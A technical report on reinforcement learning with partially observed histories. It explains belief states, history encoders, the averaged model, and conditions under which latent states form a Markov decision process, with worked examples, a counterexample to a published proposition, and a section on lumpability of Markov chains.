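# Markov latent states learned from partially observed histories

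## What is a latent state of a history?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn how to act from rewards. An agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game, repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most of the theory assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, but real agents seldom do. A camera shows one side of a room, and a card player cannot see the other hands. Such an agent can only base its actions on its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Histories get long, so in practice the agent compresses its history into a smaller latent state. Whether it can treat the latent state as if it were the complete state depends on what information the compression discards.

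### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a fully observed task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that lies $k$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its worth. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value function is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a state onward:

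$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;\Big|\; s_t = s\Big].$$

The word "Markov" refers to a conditional independence. Given the present state and action, the future does not depend on the past:

$$P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_0, a_0).$$

Under the Markov property, the past can strongly affect the future, but only through the present state. Whether the property holds therefore depends on how one describes the state as well as on the world. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose state is its current camera image. The robot can have different velocities in two identical images, so the same action can lead to different places. Adding recent images or a velocity estimate to the state may make it Markov.

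A good deal hangs on the property. When it holds, the value function satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big(R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big),$$

which lets an agent work out long-run values from single steps. As Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, point out, some optimal policy then needs neither memory nor randomness.

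### Partial observability, with and without a hidden state

There are two ways to define a task in which the agent sees only part of the state. The older is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state $s$ is hidden from the agent. The agent instead receives an observation $o$ that depends on $s$. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes the next hidden state and its observation with one joint probability, $P(s', o' \mid s, a)$.

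The other definition has no hidden state. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) treats the environment as a black box that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. Two functions specify the box: the probability $P(o' \mid h, a)$ of the next observation given the history $h$ and the action $a$, and the expected reward given the same history and action. The history starts with the first observation and grows by one action and one observation at a time, so that $h' = (h, a, o')$. An observer could record everything in this definition. Two models with quite different hidden states can produce the same black box, and no amount of interaction would then distinguish them.

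Authors differ on whether the history includes past rewards. Ni and colleagues leave them out because they assume the agent does not see rewards while acting, whereas Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, includes them. The choice matters when a reward carries information about the environment. An agent that sees its rewards can treat them as part of the observation.

### The history is always a Markov state

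Any black box of this kind becomes an MDP when the state is the whole history. From history $h$ and action $a$, the process moves to $(h,a,o')$ with probability $P(o' \mid h,a)$. No further information from the past could improve the prediction, because the state already contains all of it. *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) gives the resulting equations for the optimal policy, but only as a baseline for comparison with more efficient ones.

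The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible observations and four actions, there are already about $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ possible histories by the tenth observation. This growth makes policies on histories hard to optimize and, according to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), hard even to represent.

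A second difficulty is that no history occurs twice within one unbroken run, because each is longer than the one before it. The Bellman equation still holds, but it relates the value of each history only to the values of longer ones. Hutter points out that an agent therefore cannot learn by counting what happened after earlier occurrences of the same history. An agent that restarts in separate episodes can meet a short history again, but long histories rarely repeat because there are so many possible ones.

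### Encoders and latent policies

An encoder is a function $\phi$ that maps each history to a latent state, $z = \phi(h)$. Equivalently, it sorts histories into bins, one for each latent state. Useful encoders fall between returning the history unchanged, which provides no compression, and mapping every history to the same constant, which discards all information. One common encoder keeps the last few observations (frame stacking). Another is a recurrent neural network, which updates its latent state using the previous one, the action and the new observation. A latent policy $\pi(a \mid z)$ depends only on the latent state, so it gives the same action probabilities for all histories that share one.

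That restriction can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns. Sinha and Mahajan describe an agent that walks along an endless row of cells. In every cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of -1 and sends it back to the first cell. The agent sees one of two colors, but the color does not determine which action is right. An agent that counts its steps always knows where it is and earns $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The best fixed rule that assigns one action to each color earns $(1+\gamma-\gamma^2)/(1-\gamma^3)$, or about 4. A policy that changes with time can never beat the best fixed policy in an MDP, but it does here because the color is not a Markov state.

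### The belief state

For the hidden-state definition there is a classical encoder that loses nothing relevant. The belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history, $b(s) = P(s \mid h)$. After action $a$ and observation $o'$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s P(s', o' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} \sum_s P(s'', o' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}.$$

The formula follows from how the process generates its data, which *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (Jiang, 2025) sets out step by step. The process draws a hidden state from the current belief, moves to a next state, and emits an observation. The numerator is the probability that this procedure yields both $s'$ and the observation the agent saw. The denominator is the total probability of that observation, which is the black-box quantity $P(o' \mid h, a)$. The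 belief therefore also connects the two definitions of partial observability.

The update needs only the old belief, the action and the new observation, so the rest of the history can be discarded. The belief also does not depend on which policy produced the history, since the history already includes the actions. However, computing the belief requires $P(s',o' \mid s,a)$, which a learning agent in an unfamiliar environment does not know. Even with a known model, the computation can be difficult. Jiang considers simulators so complex that exact sampling from the belief is often infeasible. In these simulators, rejection sampling, a standard method, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

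### The T-maze

The T-maze is a small task that illustrates the difference between a good and a bad encoder. An agent starts at the foot of a T, walks along a corridor to a junction, and turns up or down. One arm holds a reward of 1, and we assume the other holds nothing. The first square is blue if the reward is up and red if it is down, and the two cases are equally likely. The agent sees only the color of the square it stands on. The corridor squares all look alike, and the junction looks the same whichever arm holds the reward. In the version of Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, the corridor has five squares, so there are fourteen hidden states before the episode ends (seven positions, each with two possible reward locations) but only four distinct observations.

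Suppose the latent state is just the latest observation. At the junction, the two possible goals are equally likely, so the expected reward for turning up is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12,$$

and it is the same for turning down. Someone who had the whole history would never predict one half. If the first square was blue, turning up yields 1 for certain, and if it was red, it yields 0. An observation from many steps back still improves the prediction, so the latest observation is not a Markov state. No latent policy on this encoder can find the reward more than half the time.

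If the latent state also includes one remembered bit, the color of the first square, then at the junction the agent is in (blue, junction) or (red, junction), and the reward for either turn is certain. When the corridor has a single square, the bit and the current observation determine the hidden state, which restores the Markov property. In a longer corridor, the latent state (blue, corridor) doesn't specify how many squares remain, and the number of steps already taken would help predict when the junction appears. A strictly Markov latent state must therefore also include the position, although the agent needs only the bit to choose a turn at the junction.

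The remembered bit serves as a belief about the goal. Before the first observation, each goal has probability one half. Blue appears only when the goal is "up", so seeing it raises the probability of "up" to 1. The corridor squares look the same under either goal, so they don't change the belief. A noisier maze would require more than one bit. If the first square showed the correct color only four times in five, the belief in "up" after seeing blue would be 0.8, and a second independent observation of blue would raise it to $0.64/(0.64+0.04) \approx 0.94$.

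### The averaged model

Many learning algorithms do not check whether their latent states are Markov. They proceed as if they were, or, as Majeed and Hutter (2021), in *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions*, put it, the agent "pretends". The pretence leads to a definite model. Let $w(h \mid z,a)$ be the weight of history $h$ among all the occasions in the data on which the agent was in latent state $z$ and took action $a$. The averaged model has the rewards and transitions

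$$\bar r(z,a) = \sum_{h:\,\phi(h)=z} w(h \mid z,a)\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid h,a], \qquad \bar P(z' \mid z,a) = \sum_{h:\,\phi(h)=z} w(h \mid z,a)\, P(z' \mid h,a),$$

where $P(z' \mid h,a)$ adds up the probabilities of all next observations that lead to latent state $z'$. Other names for it are surrogate MDP and effective MDP.

Every encoder has such a model. Even the constant encoder has one, with a single state and an average reward for each action. The model is an MDP by construction, whether or not the real latent states form one.

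Learning also tends to produce the averaged model. Hutter shows that if an agent counts how often each latent state follows another under each action, the frequencies converge to this model under weak conditions. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) prove a similar result in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* for a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, without building a model. The estimates converge to the solution of the averaged model, with a regularization term added, if the policy that gathers the data stays fixed and visits every pair of latent state and action infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at the usual rate.

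*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes a weakness of the weights, which is that when a policy generates the data, they always depend on that policy as well as on the environment. Suppose that the T-maze data come from an agent that remembers the first color and turns the right way with probability $q$, while the learner's latent state is only the latest observation. When this agent went up, the reward was there a fraction $q$ of the time, and the same holds for going down, so the averaged model predicts a reward of $q$ for either turn. If the agent turned at random, the prediction is one half. If the agent was an expert, the model predicts that either turn is certain to be rewarded, and a learner that relies on it will miss the reward half the time. The same encoder and environment can therefore give different models. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in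 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a single abstraction admits many abstract MDPs, depending on the weights.

The transitions can be wrong in the same way even when the original task is fully observed. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two states of a four-state MDP are merged. Under random actions, the averaged model gives one transition out of the merged state a probability of one half, but that transition can sometimes be predicted with certainty from the previous latent state and action. Remembering one extra step doesn't solve the problem, because the prediction depends on how the agent first entered the merged state, and the agent can stay there for any number of steps by repeating an action. The correct weights for averaging the two original states also change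 as the agent learns and its policy changes.

A wrong model can lead to wrong decisions. Hutter gives an example with two states and two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and always leads to state 0. Action β gives 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and leads to either state with equal probability. For every discount factor below 2/5, α is the better choice in both states. Suppose we merge the states and weight them, for each action, by the share of time an agent that always took that action would spend in each. An agent that always takes α stays in state 0 and gets 1/6 per step, while one that always takes β averages 1/4, so β is the better choice in the averaged model. Similar reversals exist for every discount factor below 1.

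The averaged model can also miss the best latent policy because that policy may have to choose actions at random. The averaged model is an MDP, so it always has a deterministic optimal policy. Sinha and Mahajan construct a task with three hidden states and no informative observations, in which the best fixed latent policy at $\gamma = 0.9$ chooses randomly between two actions, taking one of them with probability about 0.39.

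In all these cases, the encoder maps histories with different futures to the same latent state, and the averaged model averages over them. If every history in a latent state led to the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next latent state, the weights would drop out of both sums, and the averaged model would be exact whichever policy had gathered the data.

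## Which conditions make the latent states a Markov decision process?

There are several definitions of a Markov latent state. One requires all histories in a latent state to have the same expected reward and the same probabilities of the next latent state. Some definitions are weaker and some are stronger. Under the weakest, the latent states form an MDP, but the best policy in that MDP can earn half the reward the agent could have earned.

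### The five conditions

Let $h' = (h,a,o')$ be the next history, $z = \phi(h)$ and $z' = \phi(h')$. Ni and colleagues work with five conditions on the encoder. The reward condition (RP) requires a function $R_z$ such that, for every history and action,

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h,a] = R_z(\phi(h),a). \qquad \text{(RP)}$$

Two histories that share a latent state must have the same expected reward, but their reward distributions can differ. For example, one history can be followed by a reward of 1 with certainty, and the other by a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability.

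The latent prediction condition (ZP) makes the same demand of the next latent state:

$$P(z' \mid h,a) = P_z(z' \mid \phi(h),a). \qquad \text{(ZP)}$$

Once the agent knows its latent state and its action, nothing else in the history improves its prediction of the next latent state.

The latent Markov condition (ZM) compares the current latent state only with earlier latent states and actions:

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, z_1, a_1) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t). \qquad \text{(ZM)}$$

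This is the standard Markov property applied to the encoder's outputs. Allen, Parikh and colleagues stated a condition for fully observed states, which this one extends to histories. We also assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every time step. An observer who records only latent states and actions could check ZM. ZP is harder to satisfy because the history also contains everything the encoder discarded.

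The last two conditions concern observations. The observation prediction condition (OP) requires that the latent state predict the next observation as well as the whole history does, and the recursion condition (Rec) requires that the agent be able to update its latent state without going back to the history:

$$P(o' \mid h,a) = P_o(o' \mid \phi(h),a), \qquad \text{(OP)}$$

$$\phi(h') = \psi(\phi(h),a,o'). \qquad \text{(Rec)}$$

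A recurrent network satisfies Rec by construction if its latent state is everything it carries from one step to the next.

RP, ZP, OP and Rec depend only on the environment and the encoder. ZM also depends on how the agent chooses actions, because its probabilities average over all histories that fit a given latent sequence, and a policy can make some of those histories more common than others. This dependence disappears if the actions come from a latent policy. The probability of a history is then a product of environment probabilities and policy factors $\pi(a_k \mid z_k)$. Histories with the same latent states and actions have the same policy factors, so these factors cancel, and every latent policy that tries all actions gives the same left-hand side in ZM. Below, ZM assumes a latent policy unless stated otherwise.

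### Example 1: a constant encoder

At every step the agent sees the result of a fresh coin toss. It earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the side it sees and 0 otherwise. The encoder maps every history to the same latent state.

The next latent state is then certain, so ZP and ZM hold. Rec holds because there is nothing to update, and OP holds because the next toss is fair whatever came before. Only RP fails, because the action "heads" earns 1 after heads and 0 after tails, but the averaged model predicts one half in both cases. A latent policy earns one half per step, while an agent that looks at the coin earns 1.

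Ni and colleagues point out that a constant encoder always satisfies ZP, so ZP must be paired with another condition, such as RP. They also show that this condition can be a correct optimal value function, in which case RP follows.

### How the conditions imply one another

ZP implies ZM. Write $z_{1:t}$ for the latent states $z_1, \dots, z_t$, and $a_{1:t}$ likewise for the actions. One can predict from these by averaging over the histories that fit them:

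$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t}) = \sum_h P(h \mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t})\, P(z_{t+1} \mid h,a_t) = P_z(z_{t+1} \mid z_t,a_t).$$

Every history in the sum has the same latent state $z_t$, so under ZP the second factor is the same for all of them. Since the weights add up to 1, the sum equals that factor. The argument holds for any policy, including one that depends on the whole history.

OP and Rec together imply ZP. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

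$$P(z' \mid h,a) = \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid h,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\phi(h,a,o')=z'] = \sum_{o'} P_o(o' \mid z,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\psi(z,a,o')=z'].$$

OP justifies the change in the first factor, and Rec justifies the change in the second. The right-hand side depends on the history only through $z$. Subramanian and colleagues give this proof and recommend verifying OP and Rec instead of checking ZP directly, because ZP is rather abstract and the other two conditions are easier to verify for some models.

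Although ZP is a statement about a single step, it extends to any number of steps. For two actions fixed in advance,

$$P(z_{t+2} \mid h_t,a_t,a_{t+1}) = \sum_{z_{t+1}} P_z(z_{t+1} \mid z_t,a_t)\,P_z(z_{t+2} \mid z_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

We can replace the history $h_{t+1}$ with $z_{t+1}$ because ZP holds at time $t+1$, and $h_t$ with $z_t$ because ZP holds at time $t$. Repeating this step gives the result for $k$ actions. If RP also holds, the latent state predicts the expected reward $k$ steps ahead as well as the history does. An agent can therefore plan by running its latent model forward, without generating any observations.

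### RP and ZP preserve optimal values

Let $V_n(h)$ be the largest expected discounted reward that an agent with history $h$ can collect in its next $n$ steps, using any policy. Then $V_0(h) = 0$ and

$$V_{n+1}(h) = \max_a \Big( \mathbb{E}[r \mid h,a] + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid h,a)\, V_n(h') \Big).$$

$V_0$ is zero everywhere, so it depends on the history only through its latent state. Suppose $V_n$ does too, so $V_n(h') = \bar V_n(z')$. The reward term equals $R_z(z,a)$ by RP, and the sum equals $\sum_{z'} P_z(z' \mid z,a)\,\bar V_n(z')$ by ZP, so $V_{n+1}$ also depends only on the latent state. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, $V_n$ is within $\gamma^n R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal value. This bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the optimal value is also a function of the latent state.

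The optimal value of each action follows in the same way. An agent that solves the latent MDP and takes the best action in each latent state does as well as any agent with access to the full history. Replacing the maximum with an average over a latent policy's actions shows that the latent model also gives the correct value of every latent policy. Subramanian and colleagues prove the result for tasks of fixed length by working backward from the last step, and Sinha and Mahajan state it for tasks that never end.

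A latent state with both properties is an information state. Subramanian and colleagues define the term in two ways, one requiring RP and ZP and the other requiring RP, Rec and OP. They call the definitions equivalent in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they say that Rec and OP are stronger than ZP, and prove it with an example. In the example, the state has two parts that evolve independently given the action, and the reward depends only on one of them. A similar case is a robot in a room where a television shows a film. If the robot's reward and movements depend only on its position, then position satisfies RP and ZP, but not OP, because earlier frames of the film help to predict the next one.

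The same paper lists a number of exact information states:

- In an MDP, the current state is one.
- If the dynamics and rewards of an MDP on the number line are the same for $s$ and $-s$, the distance $|s|$ is enough. The sign changes which observation comes next, but not the probabilities of the distances.
- If the agent sees each state only after a delay, it can use the last state it has seen together with the actions it has taken since.
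- In a POMDP, the belief state works.
- If a POMDP has linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the mean of the belief is enough.

In the machine maintenance problem, an information state can look much smaller than the belief. A machine wears out as it runs, but the operator can't see the wear. The operator can stop the machine for an inspection, at a cost, and then repair or replace it. The latent state is the machine's condition after the last inspection and the number of steps since then. Suppose a working machine breaks down with probability 0.1 per step. If it was working when last inspected, it still works after $k$ steps with probability $0.9^k$, which is about 0.35 for ten steps. The pair therefore determines the expected cost. It is also enough to predict the next pair, since running the machine adds one to the count and an inspection resets it. An operator who doesn't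 know the breakdown rate can track this pair but can't compute the belief.

A fixed window of recent observations and actions satisfies Rec, but Sinha and Mahajan note that it is usually not an information state. In the T-maze, any window shorter than the corridor loses the color of the first square before the agent reaches the junction.

Older work sometimes defines "information state" differently. According to Subramanian and colleagues, Kumar and Varaiya (1986) defined it by recursion alone, which even a constant encoder satisfies. Adlakha and coauthors (2012) used a stricter definition than the one used here, also requiring the latent state to predict the hidden state.

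### Bisimulation

One can also define self-predictive abstractions without mentioning a latent model. A bisimulation is a way of sorting histories into classes such that, for every action, any two histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the same class satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h_1,a] = \mathbb{E}[r \mid h_2,a] \quad\text{and}\quad P(z' \mid h_1,a) = P(z' \mid h_2,a) \;\text{ for every class } z'.$$

Ni and colleagues prove that this pairwise definition is equivalent to RP and ZP. If the latent model exists, both histories have the values it gives, so they have the same values as each other. Conversely, if all histories in a class have the same values, those values define the latent model.

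The equality concerns the probabilities of classes, so the two histories may lead to quite different observations. The definition is circular because whether two histories belong in the same class depends on how the encoder sorts later ones. Since the definition compares histories in pairs, two histories that share a latent state but differ in their expected reward or next latent state are enough to show that an encoder fails.

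### Example 2: Markov latent states that hide what matters

If only RP and ZM hold, the transition probabilities are the same for all latent policies and the rewards depend only on the latent state and action. The latent MDP therefore correctly models what happens under these policies and gives each one its true value. The agent can use it to find the best latent policy, but RP and ZM don't guarantee that this policy performs well compared with policies that use the history.

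Let each observation be a pair of bits $(z,w)$. The bit $w$ is a fresh fair coin toss. The next $z$ is $w \oplus a$, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. The reward is $z$. The encoder keeps only $z$.

RP holds because the reward is the latent state. ZM also holds, because a latent policy chooses its action without knowing $w$, so the next $z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the earlier latent states and actions were. ZP fails because the history contains $w$ and therefore determines the next $z$.

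An agent that sees $w$ can always choose the action that differs from it and so make the next $z$ equal to 1. From the next step on it earns 1 per step, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ is worth

$$0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = 9.$$

Every latent policy earns an average reward of one half per step, so its value is 4.5. The latent MDP correctly assigns this value to each policy, but nothing in it shows that a value of 9 was possible.

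The model can also go wrong if the data come from a policy that sees $w$. Suppose this policy chooses the action that differs from $w$ with probability $q$ and the other action with probability $1-q$. Each action then leads to $z' = 1$ a fraction $q$ of the time, so the averaged model has

$$\bar P(z'=1 \mid z,a) = q \quad \text{for both actions.}$$

With random data ($q = \tfrac12$), the model is correct for latent policies. With expert data ($q=1$), it predicts a future reward of 9 for every policy, but a latent policy that relies on the model still earns 4.5. Both data sets satisfy the equation in ZM, so checking ZM on recorded data would not reveal the problem.

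Other policies can make ZM itself fail. If the data-gathering agent always picks $a_t = w_t \oplus z_{t-1}$, the next latent state is $w_t \oplus w_t \oplus z_{t-1} = z_{t-1}$. The previous latent state then determines the next one, but the current latent state and action carry no information about it if the first two values of $z$ were independent fair bits. None of this can happen under ZP, because the weights drop out of the averaged transitions.

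### From observation-predictive to policy-preserving encoders

Ni and colleagues arrange encoders by how many distinctions they have to keep. From the most demanding to the least, the order is:

1. Observation-predictive encoders satisfy RP, OP and Rec.
2. Self-predictive encoders satisfy RP and ZP.
3. Value-preserving encoders merge two histories only if every action has the same optimal value in both.
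4. Policy-preserving encoders merge two histories only if the same action is optimal in both.

An encoder that meets one of these descriptions also meets every description below it. The proofs above cover the first two implications. The last holds because the optimal values determine the optimal action if a fixed rule breaks ties.

None of the steps can be reversed. The robot that ignores the television has a self-predictive encoder that does not predict observations. An encoder can also preserve value without being self-predictive. Suppose there are two situations in which the action makes no difference. The first gives a reward of 0.9 now and nothing later, while the second gives nothing now and a reward of 1 at the next step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ both have a value of 0.9, so a value-preserving encoder may merge them, even though they differ in their rewards and in what comes next. A model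 that averages them with equal weights predicts an immediate reward of 0.45 and a probability of one half of receiving 1 at the next step, which gives the correct value, $0.45 + 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.9$. Any other weights give the same value.

The last case comes from the T-maze, where the encoder that keeps the first color and the current observation preserves the optimal policy but merges all the corridor squares, which have different values. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a square one step closer to the reward is worth about 11% more.

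A Markovian abstraction, which satisfies RP and ZM, does not fit into this order. Every self-predictive encoder is Markovian, since ZP implies ZM. Below that level, an encoder can be Markovian without preserving values or policies, as Example 2 shows. It can also preserve the optimal policy without being Markovian, as the T-maze encoder does in a long corridor. Even preserving values does not guarantee Markov latent states. When every reward is zero, all encoders preserve values, including those that violate ZM.

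### Example 3: a bit that comes back too late

OP asks for good predictions of observations, which sounds at least as demanding as ZP. Without Rec, however, it guarantees much less.

At step 1 the agent sees a fair bit $b$ and must immediately bet on its value. At steps 2 and 3 it sees only a blank screen. At step 3 it receives a reward of 1 if the bet was right and 0 otherwise. The latent state at step 1 contains only the step number. From step 2 on, it also contains the bit and the bet, which the encoder looks up in the raw history.

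RP holds because the rewards at the first two steps are zero and the latent state at step 3 shows whether the bet was right. OP holds because the agent can predict every blank screen with certainty. Rec fails at the transition to step 2 because $b$ is not in the latent state at step 1, the bet, or the blank screen. ZP fails at the same transition because the history and the bet determine the next latent state, while the current latent state and the bet leave two equally likely values.

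A latent policy has to bet before the bit enters its latent state, so it wins half the time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with the reward two steps away, its expected return is 0.405, compared with 0.81 for an agent that uses what it sees. ZM also holds here, because the earlier latent state contains nothing that helps predict the bit. So RP, ZM and OP together are still not enough for good decisions.

One-step OP does not guarantee multi-step OP. If the task is changed so that the screen shows $b$ again at step 3, OP still holds at each step, because the observation after step 1 is blank and the latent state contains the bit by step 2. But at step 1, the history is enough to predict the screen at step 3 with certainty, while predicting it from the latent state is no better than guessing. Ni and colleagues prove that one-step OP does imply multi-step OP in an MDP, and cite a counterexample for POMDPs.

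*From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) explains why, in processes without actions, a state that predicts the next $k$ observations may not be able to update itself. Such a state can leave out information that matters only after those $k$ observations. One step later, the state must predict one observation further ahead, which may require the missing information. The smallest extension of such a state that can always update itself is one that predicts the entire future.

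### Example 4: does ZP imply Rec?

Ni and colleagues claim in Proposition 6 that ZP implies both ZM and Rec, but ZP does not imply Rec. The counterexample below was derived for this report and does not come from any of the papers.

At step 1 the agent sees a fair bit $b$, its latent state is a constant, and its action has no effect. At step 2 it sees an independent fair bit $c$, and its latent state becomes $b \oplus c$. It then earns a reward of 1 if its action equals $b \oplus c$, and the episode ends.

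ZP holds. Whatever $b$ is, the coin makes $b \oplus c$ equal to 0 or 1 with probability one half each:

$$P(z_2 = 1 \mid b = 0) = P(c = 1) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(z_2 = 1 \mid b = 1) = P(c = 0) = \tfrac12.$$

Rec fails. If the agent sees $c = 0$, its next latent state is 0 when $b = 0$ and 1 when $b = 1$. The previous latent state, the action and the new observation are the same in both cases, so no function of these three can determine the next latent state. RP holds, and so does OP, since the coin is fair whatever the history.

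The published proof starts from the fact that, under ZP, the next latent state is independent of the history given the current latent state and the action. It then uses d-separation, a method for reading independences off a diagram of which variables influence which, to conclude that this independence still holds when the new observation is also given. But the history influences the next latent state directly in that diagram, so d-separation does not establish any independence between them. Under ZP they are independent only because the probabilities happen to balance, and learning $c$ can make them dependent. In the example, $b$ is independent of $b \oplus c$ before the toss but determines it once $c$ is known.

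Ni and colleagues did not withdraw the proposition in their latest revision, from April 2024. Subramanian and colleagues claim only the converse, that Rec and OP imply ZP, so their results are compatible with the counterexample. Their television example does not settle the matter, because the robot can tell its new position from its new observation and Rec holds there. The mistake has little effect on the other results of Ni and colleagues, because they assume Rec throughout and do not need Proposition 6 for their ordering of encoders.

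The proposition becomes true if the latent state also determines the latest observation. Under ZP, all histories with latent state $z$ have the same set of possible next latent states after action $a$. From a given history, each possible observation $o'$ leads to exactly one state in this set, and by assumption that state determines $o'$. So exactly one state in the set corresponds to each possible $o'$, and $z$, $a$ and $o'$ are enough to identify it. The argument fails in Example 4 because the latent state $b \oplus c$ does not determine $c$.

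Planning is sound even without Rec, because the proof that RP and ZP preserve optimal values never uses it. In Example 4 the optimal action in the latent MDP is the one equal to $z_2$, and an agent that takes it always earns the reward. But the agent must first work out $z_2$. If it kept only the constant latent state, it has lost $b$ and can only guess after seeing $c$. It therefore has to store the raw history, or at least the bit $b$, alongside its latent state. This is a problem for a controller with a small fixed memory, but not for an encoder that rereads the whole history at every step, as a transformer can.

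Other authors treat the two requirements separately. Sinha and Mahajan start with a state that the agent updates recursively and then ask whether it also satisfies RP and ZP. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists recursive updating and predictive sufficiency as separate axioms.

| | RP | ZM | ZP | OP | Rec | Best latent policy compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
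| Example 1: constant encoder | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | half |
| Example 2: hidden coin | yes | yes | no | no | yes | half |
| Example 3: late bit | yes | yes | no | yes | no | half |
| Example 4: XOR update | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | equal |

### Strong and weak lumpability

The difference between ZP and ZM is older than reinforcement learning. A Markov chain is a process with states and transition probabilities but no actions or rewards. If we group its states and record only which group the chain is in, the resulting process may not be Markov. In *Finite Markov Chains* (1976, first published in 1960), Kemeny and Snell call a chain lumpable if the grouped process is Markov with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. Later authors call this strong lumpability. Kemeny and Snell's criterion is that all states in a group must have the same total probability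 of moving into each group.

One example is the weather in the Land of Oz. A nice day is followed by rain or snow with equal probability, never by another nice day. After a day of rain or snow, the weather stays the same with probability 1/2 and changes to each of the other two kinds with probability 1/4. Rain and snow can be merged into "bad weather" because each is followed by a nice day with probability 1/4. Nice weather and snow cannot be merged, because rain follows nice weather with probability 1/2 and follows snow with probability 1/4.

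ZP is this criterion applied to histories, separately for each action. In *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain*, Crane, Holroyd and Russell (2026) state the criterion for chains with infinitely many states, which is needed here because histories can grow without limit. They also note that computer scientists who study concurrent processes call the corresponding relation between states a bisimulation.

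A chain is weakly lumpable if the merged process is Markov for at least one starting distribution. Kemeny and Snell give an example with three states and the transition probabilities

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/2 \\ 0 & 1/6 & 5/6 \\ 7/8 & 1/8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Merging states 2 and 3 fails the criterion for strong lumpability, because the probability of moving to state 1 is 0 from state 2 and 7/8 from state 3. But if the chain starts in state 1, it is twice as likely to be in state 3 as in state 2 when it enters the merged group, and this ratio holds for as long as it stays there. The probability of returning to state 1 at the next step is therefore always $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac78 = \tfrac7{12}$, so the merged process is Markov.

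Now suppose the chain starts in state 3. If it is still in the merged group one step later, it must be in state 2, and it cannot move to state 1 on the next step. If it stays in the group for another step, the probability of moving to state 1 rises to 35/48. The merged process's next transition now depends on its past as well as its current state, although the underlying chain's transition probabilities have not changed.

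Kemeny and Snell give two reasons why the past can be irrelevant. Knowing which state within the group the chain occupies may not help predict the next group, as with rain and snow. Or it may help, but the past of the merged process gives no information about which state that is, as when the chain above starts in state 1. Crane and colleagues call a lumping exact when the proportions within each group stay fixed whatever the past. They remark that most known examples of weak lumpability are either strong or exact, and that the exact ones tend to be the surprising ones.

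ZM corresponds to weak lumpability. For a fixed latent policy, the histories form a Markov chain whose starting distribution is set by the environment, and ZM makes the merged chain Markov for that starting distribution. The encoder in Example 2 is an exact lumping. The discarded bit $w$ would determine the next latent state, but the earlier latent states give no information about it, so its two values remain equally likely.

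Entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits, puts both conditions on one scale. Let $X_t$ be the state of the underlying chain and $Z_t$ its group. More information can only reduce uncertainty on average, so

$$H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t) \;\ge\; H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, Z_{t-1}, \dots) \;\ge\; H(Z_{t+1} \mid X_t).$$

For chains that have settled into their long-run behavior, *Software in the natural world* (2024) characterizes weak lumpability by equality in the first of two such inequalities and strong lumpability by equality in both. In Example 2, with the action held fixed, the three values are 1, 1 and 0 bits. The next latent state is completely uncertain given the latent past, but the full history determines it.

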